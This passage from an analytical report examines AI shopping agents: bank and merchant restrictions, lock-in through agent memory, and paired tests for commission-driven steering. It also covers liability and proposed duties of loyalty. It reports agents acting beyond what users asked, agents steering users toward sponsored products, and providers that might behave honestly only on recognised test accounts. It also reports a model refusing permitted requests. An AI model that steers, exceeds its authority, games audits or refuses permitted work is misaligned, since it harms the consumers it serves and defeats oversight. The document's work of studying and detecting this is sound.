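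The restrictions respond partly to agents already operating inside customers' accounts. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that banks had found unauthorised agents there, some of which appeared to attempt actions nobody had asked for (Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026)). Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, lists login details, permissions and financial data among the concerns. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that banks went further in November, telling customers they would bear the consequences if an agent was hacked or made a mistake.

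Blocking an agent from a bank account does not by itself stop it from shopping. ChatGPT Wallet, for instance, pays with a card token and doesn't need the customer's banking password. Restricting account access matters more for tasks such as switching savings accounts or finding a forgotten subscription. An agent with read-only access can find the subscription, but the customer has to stop the payment or move the savings.

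### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Banks have a strong safety case for caution. A customer can return an unwanted purchase but may never recover a large transfer to the wrong account. Banks also built their fraud defences to recognise people, and an agent that logs in with a customer's real password can look like either the customer or a thief. Speakers described this weakness in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The article cites $12.5 billion in fraud losses that US consumers reported in 2024, but that figure covers all kinds of fraud and is little evidence of the risk from agents.

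Banks could also lose money because of agents, even if the agents make no mistakes. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. Suppose a customer keeps $8,000 in an account that pays no interest, while another bank pays 3%. An agent that moved the money would earn the customer $240 a year and cost the first bank a cheap source of funds.

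Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) lists moving idle cash into better accounts as one possible use of the agents that British banks are racing to adopt. A bank's agent might do this well among the bank's own accounts, but the bank has less reason to let it send money to a competitor.

Merchants can make a similar safety argument. When an agent orders the wrong thing, the merchant has to handle the return. Automated visits can also be attempts to commit fraud or buy up scarce stock. Merchants also want a direct relationship with their customers so they can resolve problems and recommend other products.

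Advertising gives large shops another reason to exclude agents. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024. Shoppers who delegate to an agent don't see sponsored listings, so admitting outside agents could make a shop's advertising less valuable. A shop that keeps customers with its own assistant can still influence what they see.

Merchants could reply that agents use services without paying for them. An agent might read a large shop's kettle reviews, which cost money to collect and check, and then buy the kettle elsewhere. Human shoppers do this too, but agents could make it routine. This is a reasonable argument for limiting agents' heavy use of a site or charging for it, but a weaker one for refusing an agent whose user wants to buy something there.

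An agent that identifies itself, stays within a spending limit and has its user approve every order poses much less risk of fraud and error. If a shop still refuses such an agent while its own assistant does the same job, the shop is probably protecting its ability to steer customers. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is not a clear test of this, because Perplexity wouldn't identify its agent. But Amazon had already said that it would not authorise Perplexity's products, so identification would only have made them easier to block.

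### How memory ties a consumer to one agent

Consumers can also lose access to alternatives because leaving their current agent is too much trouble. After a year of shopping, an agent typically holds four kinds of information:

- facts the consumer entered, such as an address or a shoe size
- a history of searches, orders and returns
- its own inferences, such as a preference for dark roast coffee
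- permissions, including spending limits and connections to shops and cards

A new agent starts without any of this. Shimizu and colleagues' experiment suggests that it might need 30 to 40 answers from the consumer for each kind of shopping just to learn when it can buy without asking. Five kinds could take 150 to 200 answers, or perhaps half an hour at ten seconds each, but the agent will probably also order a few things the consumer doesn't want.

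The cost of leaving an agent sets a rough limit on how much steering a consumer will put up with. Suppose someone values the trouble of switching at $60, and their agent's bias costs them $3 a month. Switching would take 20 months to pay for itself, so they might sensibly stay with an agent they know to be biased. If switching cost only $6, it would pay for itself in two months. Making it easier to leave therefore limits steering even when no regulator detects it, although the consumer still has to suspect it.

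When a shop excludes outside agents, its own assistant can still learn from every order placed there, while an outside agent that can't enter the customer's account learns nothing from those orders. This gives the shop's assistant an information advantage over its rivals that grows the longer the exclusion lasts.

### Portability, identification and open payments

Data portability would let a consumer take information from one agent to another. EU data protection law already gives people a right to receive personal data they have provided, in a format that software can read. Regulators interpret this to include a record of the person's activity but not what a company has inferred from it. For example, a consumer could take their record of coffee orders but might have to leave behind the agent's inference that they prefer dark roast.

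That omission may sometimes help. If the old agent had steered someone towards a sponsor's coffee for a year, a new agent that inherited its conclusions would continue the bias without being paid for it. The order history alone would reflect some of that steering. A good transfer would separate what the consumer said from what the agent guessed, and let the consumer delete the guesses. It would also need safeguards, because a dishonest new provider could learn from a complete memory how much its user is willing to spend.

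The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) goes further for the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. They must give a user, or a company the user authorises, continuous access to data from the user's activity. This could let an independent agent see someone's past Amazon purchases, but it doesn't give the agent a right to place an order.

Shops need a way to identify agents that is harder to fake than a user-agent string, which any software can copy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in 2025, uses digital signatures. The agent signs its request with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against the matching public key. The shop then knows which agent sent the request and can hold its provider responsible for bad behaviour. A valid signature does not prove that the agent has understood its user or is loyal to them.

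Identifying agents also makes it easier to exclude them or show them higher prices than people see. Whoever keeps the list of trusted agents could leave out small providers. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet was bad for accountability, but such a refusal is understandable when identifying an agent only gets it blocked.

Open payment standards would let any participating agent pay at any participating shop, so an agent's provider wouldn't need a separate deal with each shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025), for example, uses signed "mandates" that record what the consumer has authorised, such as buying a kettle for up to $50. The shop and the payment company can check the mandate, and the consumer doesn't have to hand over a banking password. But a shop can adopt the standard and still turn away agents it dislikes, and the standard doesn't stop a biased agent from buying a kettle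 that is worse for the consumer than another it could have chosen.

| Remedy | What it would make easier | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Leaving an agent without starting again | Shops that refuse the new agent; bias in the old agent's memory |
| Agent identification | Telling a customer's agent from a fraudster | Blocking or overcharging agents because of who made them |
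| Open payment standards | Paying at many shops with limited authority | Biased choices; shops that don't take part |

None of these remedies requires a shop or bank to give consumers' agents access. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a legal presumption in agents' favour. European open banking law offers a more detailed model. Banks must let authorised companies view accounts and start payments when the customer agrees. They may refuse only for documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report a refusal to the regulator.

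A similar rule could require the largest shops to admit identified agents that meet published security conditions. It should probably exempt small merchants, which would struggle with the technical cost and would lose sales if they turned agents away without good reason. The rule would also have to cover how shops treat the agents they admit. Otherwise, a shop could admit outside agents but obstruct them with pop-ups to make its own assistant look better.

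## How steering could be detected and who would answer for it

Letting outside agents into shops helps consumers only if someone can tell when those agents are disloyal. Suppose a consumer suspects that a commission made an agent recommend kettle B, and takes a screenshot of the recommendation. The screenshot is weak evidence, because an agent gives different answers to different people and often to the same person on different days. If an honest agent would pick B in 30 of 100 such conversations, one recommendation of B could easily be honest. The screenshot also can't show what the agent would have picked without the commission. When an agent buys by itself, there may be no recommendation to capture.

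### Testing an agent with and without a commission

A paired test gives much better evidence. The investigator sends the agent the same request many times, half while B's seller pays a commission and half while it doesn't. Prices, available kettles and account history stay the same. If the agent picks B more often when its seller pays, the commission is the likely cause.

Chance can also produce a gap, so the investigator needs enough trials. Testing at the 5% level means that an agent unaffected by commissions has a 5% chance of failing anyway. A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size. If the agent picks B with probability p₁ without the commission and p₂ with it, the number of trials needed in each group is about:

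n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For two sizes of effect, the formula gives:

- **A rise from 30% to 50%:** 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.20² ≈ 90 trials per group
- **A rise from 30% to 35%:** 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370 trials per group

Crude steering is therefore easy to find, but a small test can miss a provider that steers only one consumer in 20. An investigator who tests 20 honest agents at the 5% significance level should also expect one to fail by chance, and so should test a failing agent again before making an accusation.

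Outsiders usually can't switch a commission on and off, but a regulator could order the provider to do so on a test copy of the agent. A consumer group could ask a cooperating merchant to join and leave the provider's commission scheme several times, so that a model update that coincides with one switch doesn't distort the result. To test for steering toward the provider's own products, an investigator could swap the brand names on two kettles.

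The investigator's choice of products to test also matters. Li and colleagues chose the favoured products at random in their simulated marketplaces, so that nobody could attribute the agents' worse purchases to the favoured products being nearly as good as the best one.

The closest published example of a commission test is *TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026), a simulation in which an AI model wrote messages for an online travel agency that earns commissions, and other models played the travellers. Each traveller assessed the same trip twice, once after reading the agency's message and once after reading a bare list of facts. A fixed formula converted the traveller's impressions into a yes or no. Across 143 pairs, the agency's messages raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model, the rise was 3.5 points, which could have been chance, but a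 larger set of 270 pairs showed a statistically significant rise of 3.0 points.

Those 270 pairs show why pairing can reduce the number of trials needed. The decision changed from no to yes in eight pairs and from yes to no in none. If the messages had no effect, all eight changes would go in the same direction only about 1 time in 128.

The simulation is weak evidence about real travel sites. It used trips the travellers could easily have accepted or refused, where a small push matters most. The list of facts also contained no sales language, so the gap may come partly from ordinary enthusiasm rather than the commission.

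As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a live shopping agent favours products whose sellers pay its provider. Visa used its shopping trips to measure whether the purchases were suitable, and the test of Claude Code and Codex concerned programmers' tools. How often shopping agents steer people in ordinary use is therefore unknown.

### What a test can miss

An agent can steer a consumer with the questions it asks, before it ranks any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks only about the feature on which a sponsored product does well. The consumer answers truthfully, and a ranking system with no information about the sponsor then picks that product. An investigator who gives the ranking system a complete list of preferences would find no bias, so the test has to cover the whole conversation.

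Steering based on a customer's long history is harder to test for. A new test account has no past orders, so investigators can't use it to check whether the agent steers people who never return anything. Investigators could build up accounts over months or ask volunteers to donate their data, but two volunteers will differ in many ways besides the one under study. A provider could also recognise test accounts by their repetitive requests and treat them honestly.

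A change in how often the agent picks B doesn't measure how much consumers lose either. An investigator could estimate that loss by expressing the bias as a price difference, as Buecheler and colleagues did. A court could use a dollar figure more easily than a percentage. This method requires many more trials, though, and their audit of seven models took 113,472.

### Records and the burden of proof

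The provider could settle many of these questions from its own records. A useful log would include the request, the agent's questions, the kettles it considered, any payments connected with them, and the version of the model and its instructions. An investigator could then replay the purchase without the commission. If the provider ranks products with an explicit formula, an investigator with access to it could read the weight on commissions directly. If a language model ranks them, there may be no such weight to read, so the investigator would have to rerun the model with and without the sponsor's details.

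Payment records give only a partial account of how an agent made a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each participant received. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Even a signed record of the shopper's instructions doesn't show whether a commission affected the choice. Fuller logs would hold a detailed history of someone's life, so the law should limit how long providers keep them and who may see them.

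Normally, the person who alleges steering has to prove it. Reversing that burden, so that the provider has to show it didn't steer, would give providers a reason to keep good records. DSA Observatory (2026) argues for the reversal because companies can hide unfair practices in the architecture of a digital service. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would make businesses prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a narrower version, for cases where proof would be disproportionately difficult.

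DIGITALEUROPE objects that reversing the burden of proof would encourage "defensive over-compliance". The objection has some force if any complaint can shift the burden, since an honest provider might face thousands of demands to explain ordinary recommendations. It would be better to shift the burden only when an agent fails a paired test. The regulator would first show that commissions appear to change the agent's choices, and the provider, which has the logs, would then have to offer another explanation.

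### Who pays for a noisy kettle

Suppose a consumer in the EU gives an agent full autonomy, and it buys a €48 kettle that works but is too loud for the consumer's small flat. Who should bear the loss depends on why the agent chose that kettle.

| Cause | Who should bear the loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent preferred the kettle because it paid a commission | The provider | Proving that the commission changed the choice |
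| The shop falsely called the kettle "whisper-quiet" | The merchant | Saving the page before the shop changes it |
| The page gave the noise as 85 decibels and the agent read 58 | Probably the provider | Showing that one mistake makes the service defective |
| The consumer asked only for "a good kettle" | Usually the consumer | Deciding whether the agent should have asked about noise |

The consumer is generally bound by the agent's purchase. The European Law Institute attributes the agent's actions to the consumer and distinguishes the consumer's contract with the agent's provider from the one with the shop. If the agent does something that neither the consumer nor the provider expected, national law might invalidate the purchase. Otherwise the consumer remains bound by the contract with the shop and seeks compensation from the provider. This protects a shop that fulfilled an ordinary order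 in good faith. The Institute adds that providers must design agents so that consumers keep ultimate control, since it would be unfair to hold people to decisions they couldn't prevent.

A consumer harmed by a model error would most naturally seek a remedy under the contract with the provider. The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019) requires a digital service to meet the contract and consumers' reasonable expectations, even if they provide personal data instead of paying money. If a problem appears in a service that the provider supplies continuously, the provider has to prove that the service met the standard. The consumer can demand a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract. But a lower price doesn't help if the agent was free, and national law determines whether the provider must also pay for the bad kettle.

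Providers try to limit this liability in their terms. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report commissioned by a Stanford research initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. All four used accuracy warnings, disclaimers and caps on liability to shift much of the risk of relying on the AI's output to the user. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. In the EU, unfair terms don't bind consumers, and national courts must check for them even if the consumer hasn't objected. But a provider might keep relying on such a term until a dispute reaches court.

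Several causes can also combine, as when a shop exaggerates and the agent ignores reviews that contradict it. Busch warns that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide losses among the consumer, the provider and the merchant. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) suggests asking which of them could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Her precedent is the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry shifted liability for certain counterfeit fraud to whichever party hadn't adopted the chip.

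Wagman's approach gives sensible answers for the kettle. The shop can easily avoid making a false claim, and the provider can improve an agent's reading of numbers far more easily than each user can check them. When a request is vague, the answer depends on the stakes. Asking one more question about a returnable €48 kettle may not be worth the interruption, but it is a small burden before booking a non-refundable holiday. If an agent books €2,000 flights without checking the dates, its provider should bear at least part of the loss.

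### Returning the kettle or disputing the payment

The consumer may not need to establish what caused an unwanted purchase. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, though the consumer usually pays to return the goods. The right applies whether the cause was steering, a mistake or a vague request, so some of the cost may fall on a shop that did nothing wrong.

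Withdrawal doesn't cover some things an agent might buy, including hotel rooms for specific dates, products made to order and perishable goods such as flowers. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so returns there often depend on the shop's policy. A right to return a product also doesn't help consumers who never notice the steering.

If the shop refuses a refund, the consumer can ask the bank for one. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and EU law generally limits a payer's liability for unauthorised payments to €50 unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Cardholders can also dispute goods that never arrive or don't match their description. These rules deal with thieves and dishonest merchants, and they fit poorly with the result Wagman calls "Authorized, delivered, and wrong", in which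 the consumer authorised the agent to spend and the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

The consumer has a stronger claim if the agent exceeded a recorded limit, for example by paying €80 when it had permission to spend only €50. Even then, a bank might argue that the customer gave the agent access. Under US rules for debit cards and bank transfers, if a customer gives someone a card or access code, that person's payments normally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear how that rule applies to software. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protection against agents' mistakes as "murky".

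Product liability law won't help a consumer whose agent buys an overpriced or unsuitable kettle. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not purely financial loss, such as overpaying by €15. The kettle's maker may have to pay for damage to the kitchen if the kettle starts a fire, and the agent's maker may be liable if the agent deletes the family's photos while looking for a receipt. The directive's easier rules of proof for technically complex cases could still serve as a model for consumer law.

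The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give consumers a better claim against steering. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a breach of its new duties would connect directly to the existing remedies for unfair practices. But most people wouldn't sue over a few euros, even if the same commission affected a million purchases, so most enforcement would have to come from regulators and collective lawsuits.

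### A legal duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would go further than disclosure by restricting what the provider may do. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, argues that agents might need a stricter standard than sellers because people may trust an agent too much or be unable to judge its performance. The article adds that traditional consumer law expects the same conduct from both. Shoppers know that a kettle shop wants to sell kettles, but they use an agent because they think it is on their side.

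The idea predates AI shopping. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposed that companies that people trust with their data shouldn't design tools, or process data, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, adapt it to agents. They would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, because software has no money to pay damages. They doubt that courts would impose the duty under existing US agency law, which requires the user to control the agent directly, so they want legislation. It would contain four main obligations:

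- Disclose any business relationship that could influence the agent.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The second obligation matters most for steering because disclosure alone doesn't satisfy it. But Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. It might be years before the duty covers an agent that buys kettles. They also want companies to report serious agent failures to the FTC, since users rarely notice when an agent is disloyal and lose too little to sue.

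The draft AI AGENT Act in the US Senate would reach ordinary shopping sooner if Congress passed it. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, it would require providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user". Under that wording, a provider could still earn a commission on a kettle that its agent would have chosen anyway.

The European Law Institute is more cautious. It considered requiring agents to serve only the consumer but found full disclosure of conflicts of interest "more viable", especially for agents built into products and platforms. Disclosure is easier to combine with current business models, but the experiments on sponsorship labels give little reason to expect it to change many choices.

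### Standards for loyal agents

Providers could also promise loyalty in their contracts without waiting for a law. Greenwood proposes terms that set out observable duties, such as disclosing any seller payment that influences a recommendation, along with a file of the user's limits and preferences. He notes that software companies serving law firms often accept a limited role as the firm's agent because the firms need it to keep client communications confidential. A provider could offer ordinary consumers a similar service at a higher price, but people who use an agent without paying would then have the weakest protection.

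Greenwood tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with such a contract in its instructions. An AI judge passed it in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It also passed all three applicable checks for conflicts of interest, but three passes are almost no evidence that an agent would resist commissions across thousands of purchases. A standard would need something closer to the paired tests, with a published sample size.

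Other groups are working on voluntary standards. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project with Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, to build agents that are "loyal by design". Consumer Reports also opposes manipulation and conflicts of interest in its published standard for AI in consumer finance. Such standards help honest providers distinguish themselves, but they don't bind a provider that earns more by ignoring them.

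### Vague duties, cost and conflicting instructions

A large part of an agent's duty of loyalty can be written as a precise rule: the provider's earnings must not change what its agent chooses. A regulator can test this without deciding which product is best, by switching the commission on and off and comparing the agent's choices. A general duty to "act in the user's best interests" is too vague to enforce for many purchases. For example, nobody can prove that a quieter kettle was better than a faster one for someone who cares equally about noise and speed.

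Testing needn't be expensive. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 2,740 runs in total. At $0.50 per run, the test costs about $1,370 per product, or less than $70,000 for a sample of 50 products. A large provider could easily afford this, but a start-up might not, so regulators could require full tests only above a certain number of users. Losing commissions would cost providers far more than testing, and some free agents might disappear or start charging as a result. This is the most serious argument for allowing commissions with disclosure.

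Conflicting instructions are a harder problem because loyalty to the user doesn't settle what the user wants. In some of the failures in Greenwood's test, the model treated a permitted request as possibly beyond its authority and refused it. An agent has a duty both to act and to stay within its limits, and even a loyal agent is useless if it refuses everything.

Consumers also change their minds. Someone might set a €50 limit on Monday and tell the agent on Friday to ignore it for a sale. The agent should buy if loyalty means obedience, but it might refuse if loyalty means protecting the user's long-term interests. By refusing, it would let the provider decide how an adult may spend their own money. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to mention the limit once and then follow the newer instruction. Mentioning it five times would pressure the user in the same way the florist's chatbot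 pressures a customer who wants to cancel.
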